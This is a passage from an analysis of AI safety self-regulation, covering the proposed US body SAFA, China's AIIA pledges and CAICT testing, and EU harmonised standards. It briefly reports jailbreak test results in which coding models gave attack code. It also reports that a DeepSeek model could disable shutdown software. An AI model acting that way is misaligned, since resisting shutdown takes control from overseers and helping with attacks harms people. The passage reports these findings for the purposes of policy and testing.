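Thomas replies that competitors have reasons to police one another. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so a company will usually gain when the body enforces it. This is plausible for a rule that one founder finds easy to meet and another finds hard. It is less convincing for a rule that would slow all three, such as a long minimum testing period, since none would gain an advantage over the others by supporting it.

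Thomas therefore adds several safeguards:

- Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company owned a seat.
- Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three.
- A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups.
- Most staff would work for the regulator permanently, and people on loan from companies would serve only on the technical committees that draft rules.
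- The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to all their customers.

An independent majority of two is fragile, because on a board of 12 independent and 10 industry governors, the industry side needs only one independent vote to tie and two to win. The rule on new governors should produce independent governors whom companies respect, but it would also let five of the 10 industry governors block anyone they expected to be too strict. Thomas would give the supervising agency a veto over candidates as well, but a veto can only keep people off the board, and SAFA would have no such agency.

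The charge on computing power is probably Thomas's best idea for reducing dependence on fees. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, each would supply a third of the budget, more than twice the 15% that worries financial auditors. A charge spread over the whole industry would greatly reduce any one developer's leverage. But it would need an act of Congress, while SAFA could introduce the elected seats, independent majority and permanent staff on its own.

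SAFA could also adopt Thomas's proposal for safety officers. Each developer would name one, and the officers would form a cross-company committee that could contact the regulator's board directly. They might need a license to sign off on important evaluations. An officer who refused to approve a rushed test could then take the license to another employer. This would help safety teams withstand pressure before a launch, although the license wouldn't protect officers if SAFA withdrew it too readily.

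### Companies that stay outside

Hassabis and SAFA's founders would both start with voluntary participation, but only Hassabis's plan has a next stage in which the tests could become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the non-profit LawZero, saw practical reasons to start this way but demanded "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

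The demand is stronger against SAFA than against Hassabis's essay, because SAFA has no government partner that could make its standards compulsory. If SAFA were strict, a careless developer could stay out. Its certificates might then be informative about the companies that joined, but SAFA might never have audited the most dangerous model on the market.

Companies can have other reasons to follow voluntary standards. Thomas suggests that the federal government buy AI only from companies that comply with standards approved by CAISI. Large private customers and insurers could set similar conditions without waiting for Congress. But this works only if they can tell a strict standard from a weak one, and a customer who only wants to show that its supplier meets some standard may accept either.

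Thomas also thinks a self-regulator works hardest when the government will write the rules if the self-regulator doesn't. The agency would ask for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and it could impose its own rule if the industry's answer was inadequate. That threat looked weak in the fall of 2026. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

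Tests before public release would also miss some models. A developer might use a powerful model only inside the company, and Kahn points out that a government could build one for its armed forces without selling it. Thomas would extend the safety tests to models for internal use. SAFA's reported tasks refer to testing before deployment, so whether its tests cover internal models will depend largely on whether its founders count their own use of a model as deployment.

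### Open models and smaller developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify these open-weight models. 李 reports that SAFA would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of evaluations, but that its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

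These developers have some reason to worry about standards their competitors write. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about a federal rulebook they could not see. SAFA's founders all sell access to models whose weights they keep secret, and a free model of similar quality takes customers from them.

There are also legitimate safety reasons to treat open-weight models differently. People who download one can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if a tester later discovers a dangerous ability. A fair standard might therefore fail an open model that would be acceptable behind a company's own controls. Outsiders should look at why open models fail. A limit on how much help a model gives with a biological weapon after testers have removed its safeguards is relevant to the danger, but a rule that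 every developer must monitor all its users would exclude all open-weight models, even harmless ones.

Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Thomas would instead keep companies that deploy open-weight models outside the self-regulator and have the government agency write their rules. The agency could test open models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared, so that companies using them didn't have to repeat the tests. This would protect open developers from rules written by their competitors, but they would lose their vote, and it again requires the agency that SAFA lacks. SAFA could more easily offer a few board seats, although these would do little good if the founders could always outvote the members who held them.

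### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on when to release their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. A common testing period of 30 days would delay every member's models, and a standard that excluded one rival would risk a lawsuit.

Safety bodies have lost such cases. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held an engineering association liable after people connected with one manufacturer used its safety code to discredit a competitor's boiler device. The association had not profited, but it had let volunteers with a stake in the outcome speak in its name. SAFA would face the same risk if its founders' employees interpreted its standards.

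Industries often write common standards without breaking the law, so antitrust law does not rule out SAFA. It does give SAFA a reason to keep its procedures open and to avoid agreements about prices or the pace of development. However, some of the most valuable safety agreements would be about pace, such as a promise not to release a model until its tests are complete.

Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield them from antitrust claims. That would give the government a role in the plan again, which may be an advantage.

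### Two testers or one?

CAISI already tests some frontier models, and SAFA might too. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests, and would add to the tests it runs now. They had not settled how to divide the work.

CAISI's recent history supports their doubts. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn adds that CAISI is believed to have lost influence in disputes over which part of the government should lead on AI. A private body might be better protected from such disputes and could pay more. Thomas says a good AI engineer commands about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

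Some overlap between SAFA and CAISI would be useful. Suppose each passed 20% of unsafe models, like the strict certifier in the earlier example. Only 4% of unsafe models would get past both if their errors were unrelated, but the figure would stay close to 20% if they used the same tests, because one body would repeat the other's mistakes. The two would therefore have good reason to share results but keep some of their methods separate.

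CAISI can work with agencies that hold classified information about weapons, and OpenAI's June paper describes such federal capabilities as something no private company can replicate. In the same paper, OpenAI proposed that CAISI certify outside assessors. A few months later, it was helping to plan SAFA, a private body that would do this instead. The simplest explanation is that the federal route had stalled, and OpenAI may still prefer it. But if SAFA is established first, Congress might be tempted to leave auditor qualifications to it, and companies would have a private certificate to show whenever CAISI's findings were less favorable.

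### Licensed verifiers and Amodei's law

One alternative would have the government oversee several competing certifiers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments decide what results they want and license private firms to achieve them. AI companies would choose among the licensed firms. As introduced in 2025, a similar California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits over injuries. The bill stalled in the state senate that year.

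The legal defense would give developers a strong reason to volunteer that SAFA cannot offer. It would also make a lenient certificate more harmful, because people injured by the model might find it harder to win compensation. Developers would prefer the most lenient verifier, so the state would have to withdraw licenses often enough to stop verifiers from competing on leniency. Under SAFA, auditors could not shop around for a more lenient authority, but no public official could remove SAFA if it became too lenient. OpenAI, one of SAFA's founders, opposed "blanket safe harbors" in its June paper, so it has rejected at least the broadest form of such protection.

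Amodei has proposed a more demanding alternative, although his company, Anthropic, co-founded SAFA. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

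This outline would address several of SAFA's weaknesses. A developer could not avoid the tests by not joining, and the tests could have consequences before a model reached the public. The waiting period would also cover a developer's internal use of a model, which a pre-release test may come too late to affect. The outline would also require more of the government, which would need people who can judge whether a training run is dangerous.

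Sacks, who had seen merit in Hassabis's plan, called the November outline "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Expensive rules can protect large companies from small ones. But the power to block training would fall most heavily on the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, so a company that only wanted to keep competitors out would be unlikely to choose it. The danger of capture would be greater in the details, such as which tests count and which developers have to take them. If legislators took those details from SAFA's standards, the companies would have written much of the law themselves.

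## The record of China's AI Industry Alliance and its testing partner

AIIA, China's AI industry alliance, has the government backing that SAFA would lack. Its members are companies, but its secretariat is CAICT, the state think tank that also tests those companies' models.

### A ministry behind the association

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes CAICT as part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and AIIA as an industry consortium that the ministry guides. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to a CAICT statement that accompanied CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that includes CAICT.

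AIIA therefore fits the usual meaning of "industry association" only loosely. AIIA's members probably have less power over its staff than the Frontier Model Forum's members have over theirs, because a state institute does much of AIIA's work and a developer that left would still have to deal with the ministry. But the ministry wants the industry to grow, so AIIA has a different reason to be lenient.

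AIIA's pledges can also turn into law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to this work. A Chinese company might reasonably treat an AIIA pledge as a preview of the rules and take it more seriously than most voluntary promises. This also makes a signature harder to interpret, since a company might sign to please the ministry or to influence the coming regulation, whatever it thinks about safety.

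### Seventeen companies sign

On December 24, 2024, AIIA announced that 17 companies had signed a set of safety commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, and two state-owned telecoms groups. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises:

- set up a safety team with a named leader, and manage risks throughout a model's life;
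- test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- protect training data and users' data;
- secure the computer systems that run the models;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
- research the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots.

The second promise is firmer than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments, because a signatory would clearly break it by releasing a model without red-teaming it. But the promise sets no minimum amount of testing and doesn't require a company to delay a release, whatever the results. The first promise lets each company define its own "realistic safety risk baselines", so a company can choose a baseline that its models already meet.

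Singer compares the text with the commitments that 16 companies made at an international summit in Seoul that May. Much of the language is similar and some is identical. The Chinese version has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases, while the Seoul version calls for companies to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

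However, stricter wording did not guarantee better conduct. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and judged that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them.

CAICT followed up by asking the 17 companies to describe, by March 15, 2025, how they were carrying out their promises, including how they organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) takes this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, though the commitments had no binding enforcement.

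### The July 2025 disclosures

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA published the answers on a new website, as short summaries of 43 practices for implementing the commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the summaries "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into what individual companies did. They show what sort of safety work signatories describe, but a reader would struggle to find out whether, for example, Baidu had red-teamed a particular model, for how long and with what result.

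CAICT's statement that month was more enthusiastic, reporting that foreign experts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai had highly praised the practice and results of the voluntary commitments. It did not name the experts or describe the results. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, has since reported that the second *International AI Safety Report* highlighted the commitments. That is good evidence that the commitments exist, but not that anybody checked whether the companies kept them.

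An updated version of the commitments, now under CnAISDA's name, came out at the same conference. It added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot AI, which is one, is not among the original 17 signatories or the five new ones. A year later it released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

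The sixth promise, in which the companies agreed in 2024 to assess "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and robots, also changed. The 2025 text drops that phrase and both examples, and calls for more assessment of how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. It still refers in general terms to risks in "frontier fields", which could include loss of control. But a company that neglected to control its agents would find it easier to defend itself under the new wording.

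### A second pledge or a work plan?

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". DeepSeek's absence would be a bad sign if it had read a renewed pledge and declined to sign it.

The competing explanation is that the "second round" was AIIA's plan for follow-up work. It listed future tasks, so companies had nothing to sign yet. DeepSeek had just taken part in the disclosures about the first commitments.

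The other evidence favors the work-plan interpretation but doesn't settle the matter. Concordia AI describes the five new signatories as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. In its July statement, CAICT also described the next stage as work it would do with the signatories, through disclosure and "test verification". DeepSeek's absence from such a plan would be very weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

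The original 17 companies signed the 2024 text, and their signatures were carried over to the 2025 version, so an outsider cannot tell which of them actively agreed to the changes. If CAICT does verify the promises by testing, publishing even one check of a named company would be more useful than all 43 summaries.

### How CAICT tests and certifies

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes the plan for the 2026 round. Companies would register their models and products, and CAICT would test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicize the results. Ding notes that CAICT works with AIIA to persuade companies to take part. A developer can therefore belong to the association, sign its pledge and have its models graded by the institute that runs the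 association's secretariat.

The 2026 program had five categories: the safety of models, development platforms, finished applications and AI infrastructure, and the ability of AI to do security work. Individual tests included ones for coding models, AI smartphones and agents. As of early December 2026, CAICT does not appear to have published results from this round, so the newest public model grades are more than a year old. The delay is not evidence that the results were bad.

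Certificates from such a broad program need careful reading, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In March 2026, GMT8 Press' *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model passed the security large model* (2026) announced that a power company's model had passed a CAICT evaluation, which it called an "authoritative certification". The evaluation covered more than 20 abilities, such as detecting malicious emails and attacks on websites. It showed that the model was good at protecting computers, not that the model itself was safe, though a hurried buyer might read the certificate that way.

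CAICT's regular public updates have varied in scope. The first benchmark included questions about whether a model sought power or showed hostility to humanity. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models in a hallucination test had error rates above 10%. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected this after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Ding had also compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's the clear leader for regular updates.

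The testing is regular but not necessarily good. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists CAICT among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but adds that the quality and nature of these evaluations are "sometimes unclear". It is also unclear what score a model needs to earn a certificate, because the 2026 announcement gave few details.

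### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's most informative published test examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek. CAICT released the grades in July 2025 and the full results that November. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

The tests looked for faulty code as well as for willingness to help with cyberattacks. The main findings on misuse were:

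- People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- Asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time, so they failed to resist in nearly half of cases.

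CAICT published these bad results even though its own ministry promotes the industry. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek had all signed the safety commitments in December 2024, yet seven months later CAICT rated 11 of their 15 models as medium or high risk. Some of those models may be older than the commitments, so the ratings don't prove that the companies broke a promise, but they do show that a signature is not reliable evidence that a company's models are safe.

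CAICT described the group as medium risk overall, although its testers could get working attack code from the models about a third of the time. Another institute might reasonably have called that high risk, so the rates are a better guide than the labels.

### What an anonymous grade tells a user

Most results in CAICT's November report are anonymous, as Ding points out. The public knows how many models each developer had in the coding test and how many models received each grade, but not which model received which grade.

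Only four of the 15 models received one of the two better grades. Alibaba had nine models in the test, so at least five of them must have been rated medium or high risk.

| Developer | Models tested | Medium or high risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 9 | At least 5 | Between 0 and 2 |
| Zhipu | 4 | Between 0 and 4 | Between 0 and 2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Between 0 and 2 | Between 0 and 2 |

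Based on the published counts, DeepSeek's two models could both be among the safest in the test, or they could be the two high-risk ones. A user of either model could rely only on the group average, a 73% chance of medium or high risk and a 13% chance of high risk. These figures are the same for every model tested, so they cannot help anyone choose between them. They also don't indicate how risky newer models such as DeepSeek V4 are.

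Anonymity also makes certificates harder to interpret. Suppose CAICT had certified these 15 models. Four (27%) would have passed if a certificate required a grade of low risk or better, and 13 (87%) would have passed if medium risk were enough. Only the stricter certificate would be worth much, but a company could advertise either as a pass from a state institute.

Companies can advertise good results, as the power company's certificate shows, while bad ones are mostly published without names. A missing certificate may therefore mean that the model failed, that it is still waiting for a result, or that its developer never registered. CAICT could remove much of this doubt by publishing the list of models that entered each round, even if it withheld the failing scores.

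Some of CAICT's other findings are vaguer still. It reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it. That means the rate tripled, but a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less alarming than a rise from 20% to 60%. CAICT did not name the model or give the starting rate, so the finding is of little use to users.

There are good reasons to leave out the models' names. A list of the models that most readily write attack code would help attackers, especially when anyone can download those models. Secrecy may also make companies more willing to cooperate, as it does in the Forum's information sharing. CAICT can presumably share the results privately with the developer and the ministry, which would make the tests useful for improving models, though not for choosing one.

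But testers can publish results by name, as CAICT itself did for DeepSeek's R1. It reported, from a joint test with Ant Group, that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories of content. Ant Group and DeepSeek were both among the 17 AIIA signatories, so one signatory was helping to test another. Other organizations also name the models they test. CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the latter for a fee agreed in advance and had no veto over the findings.

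### An AIIA expert on DeepSeek

In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* that included details of its safety testing. Fang Liang, an "expert member" of AIIA, said the paper gave more "granular" details of the tests, according to tech360.tv, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*. The tests included red-teaming based on a framework from Anthropic, in which testers tried to make the model produce harmful speech. Fang also suggested that peer review might push other Chinese companies to be more open.

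Both remarks are plausible. Chinese developers had published less about risk than their American competitors, and a paper in a leading journal gives outsiders something specific to examine. But Fang was commenting on how much DeepSeek had disclosed, and a model can be unsafe even if its tests are reported in detail. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Fang had tested R1 or seen any unpublished results.

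Fang's title also makes the comment sound more official than it was. An "expert member" of AIIA is not necessarily a spokesperson for it, and the description does not include who employs Fang or whether that employer works with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had signed AIIA's commitments, so a reader would want to know about such ties before treating the comment as an outside opinion. The remarks were a comment, not an endorsement, and should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk from R1. They are slightly better evidence that DeepSeek had become more open, which readers could confirm in the paper.

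In July 2025, Yu Xiaohui, the most senior AIIA official to discuss AI risks in public, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Yu was speaking about AI in general and did not assess any member's model. Still, the warning suggests that the AIIA does not exist only to defend its members, since the head of such an association would have had little reason to raise the subject.

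### Promoting an industry while grading it

CAICT has several roles that would ideally belong to different organizations. It advises a ministry that promotes the AI industry, runs the association's secretariat, collects companies' safety promises, helps write standards and grades the models. If its tests showed that the signatories were careless, they would also show that CAICT's own pledge had achieved little. Singer and colleagues add that Chinese leaders have signaled concern about safety, but their immediate priority has been to promote AI innovation for economic growth.

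The coding results are the best evidence that, despite these conflicts, CAICT does not just promote the industry. It reported that models from three of the country's best-known developers often helped with cyberattacks, which an institute that wanted only to reassure people would not have done. The hallucination results were also unflattering.

CAICT's publication of bad news about the industry as a whole is limited evidence of its independence, because it does little harm to any particular company. Poor averages also strengthen the case for more testing and standards, which are CAICT's business. A harder test would be publishing a bad grade for a named, important company shortly before a major release that the ministry hoped would succeed. The published record contains no such case. CAICT's tests are therefore fairly reliable as a description of Chinese coding models in 2025, but they are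 a much weaker reason to trust any one certificate.

### What the tests leave out

According to Concordia AI, CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A model could do well on a compliance test by avoiding politically sensitive statements, even if it would help someone make a dangerous chemical. Legal compliance matters to a company that wants to operate in China, but it is of little use to a foreign buyer worried about catastrophic misuse.

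The report ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over a very advanced AI ranks as medium-low because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

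This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget if the estimates of likelihood are right and regularly updated. The third criterion is the weakness. If a risk gets lower priority because the technology is immature, serious work on it may not begin until the technology is ready, which is worrying because AI has been advancing so quickly. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

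The November report omits biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, although Yu had warned about them only four months earlier. Concordia AI found the omission surprising. CAICT may have worked on these dangers and kept the work secret for security reasons. But a buyer should not assume that a CAICT certificate covers them unless it explicitly mentions them.

Official attention may be shifting. A September 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's AI regulator, had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. The regulator is separate from CAICT's ministry, so CAICT's tests may not change.

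### Compulsory filing

Companies can ignore AIIA's commitments and stay out of CAICT's tests, but they must register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports that the city had more than 200 registered models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total. That implies roughly 670 or more across China, compared with the 15 in CAICT's coding test.

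Registration therefore reaches far more companies, including those with something to hide, who might avoid a voluntary test. But it reveals less about how safe a model is, because a service is either registered or not, and the register includes hundreds of very different models. In an interview that Ding summarizes, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on quick reports to the government. AIIA's signatories have promised to red-team every model before release, so their pledge goes further than the law on this point.

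In July 2026, China's standards administration approved a plan for a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, and the country's main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national research center for industrial cybersecurity, reported both developments. A mandatory standard could also bind companies that never signed AIIA's commitments, such as Moonshot.

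## The record of industry-drafted AI standards in the EU

Companies can ignore the Frontier Model Forum's briefs and AIIA's pledges without breaking any law. Some privately written standards carry more weight in the European Union, because a company that follows them can rely on them as proof that it complies with the AI Act.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Many of the requirements are broad. For example, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act sets no limit on how many qualified applicants a CV sorter may wrongly reject. Standards bodies are supposed to supply these details.

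### How a private standard gains legal force

In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. The Commission asks the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, the EU's term for standards that support a particular law. It sent its first AI request in May 2023 and a revised one in 2025.
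2. Experts in JTC 21, the joint committee that the two organizations set up in June 2021, write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend and advise, but they don't draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on each finished draft through their members, the national standards bodies.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
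6. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act. Authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to find its own way to prove compliance. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that in practice the standards can be the only way to prove it. The Ombudsman also cites a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law".

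The Commission therefore has powers that no government would have over SAFA. It can refuse to cite a weak standard, and it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

### When a provider can assess itself

For most high-risk uses, the provider checks that its own system meets the requirements. A notified body, which is an organization designated by a national authority, carries out any outside check. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out three routes for these checks.

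| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, which is often a notified body |

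For biometric systems, the people who write the standard also help determine whether an outsider examines the product. A lenient standard would both weaken the requirements and remove the examiner who might have noticed they were too weak.

Providers also classify their own systems, so a company can conclude that its product is not high-risk and skip most of the requirements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that no regulator has to approve a system before it goes on the market. A presumption of conformity can therefore rest entirely on a company's assessment of its own product against a standard that its employees helped write.

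### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership. Under their code of conduct, participants should also not reveal one another's identity or employer when sharing what they heard in a meeting.

The best public count of people working on JTC 21 comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they worked on the committee, then adding people whom others had named in posts or conference profiles.

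| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. The American companies' representatives were concentrated in a few firms. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees, as did the Chinese company Huawei, while most European companies had one.

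The list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm every person's membership. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but that seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising such work and a civil servant gains little from it. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 identifications were right, corporations and consultancies could have supplied between 39% and 68% of them, depending on who the other 57 were.

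JTC 21 surveyed its own experts in March 2025. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The Commission gave no response rate, and two months earlier it had acknowledged that most participants still came from industry.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If consultants described themselves as independents in the survey, both results could be right, since corporations alone make up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. An independent consultant could be a retired engineer or someone a technology company pays to attend. Consultants do not have to declare their clients, so even the other participants may not know who those clients are.

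### Who votes

Individual experts argue over drafts, but the national standards bodies vote on them. Each body forms its position in a national committee, and industry is well represented there too. In France, companies make up more than half of the AI committee and civil society makes up 4%. The British committee has 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry.

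A multinational can join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to make very similar points, which looked like a consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager." People who worked for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, so a Microsoft employee cannot simply vote for Microsoft, but can still choose when to press a point or let it go.

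Consumer and labour groups have a right to take part but no vote. EU law recognizes four organizations for this purpose, representing consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and both sums must cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. One non-profit expert said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

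These groups still have some influence. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains to outsiders what work is under way and how to join. Drafting works by consensus, so a persistent expert with a good argument can change a text without a vote. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi accepted that leaving technical details to standards bodies had some advantages, but objected to letting private organizations make decisions about fundamental rights.

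### The standards bodies' reply

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes public and ensure a better balance of interests.

CEN and CENELEC answered that their rules keep working documents internal, but that anyone can comment once a draft is finished. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, and pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody can find out what the committee is working on, but it doesn't help anyone find out who proposed a particular sentence.

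The Commission told the group in August 2025 that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The officials who review the drafts may therefore not know which company an author works for, though they can presumably often guess.

*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the European Ombudsman's decision of November 25, which found no maladministration and concluded that the standards go through a "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's procedure and doesn't establish that the resulting standards are strict, and most of them were not finished.

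### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence on whether industry gets the standards it wants is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard under which Anthropic is certified. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to an expert who worked on both the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also the editor of the European standard.

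Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been convenient for companies that already had certificates. But the standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organization, while the EU AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, one expert said, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. The standards committee JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what fitted the AI Act and rewrote the rest. This produced EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026.

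Industry did not get what it wanted in this case, which counts against the claim that it controls the process. A public authority with a veto stopped a weak standard, relying on a legal text that specified whose risks mattered. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and most disagreements will be harder to spot than this one, in which the entire standard was built on the wrong definition of risk.

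The new standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirement to have a quality management system, so a provider still has to show separately that its product is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Like the older certificate, it is evidence about how a company organizes its work.

### Late standards and later deadlines

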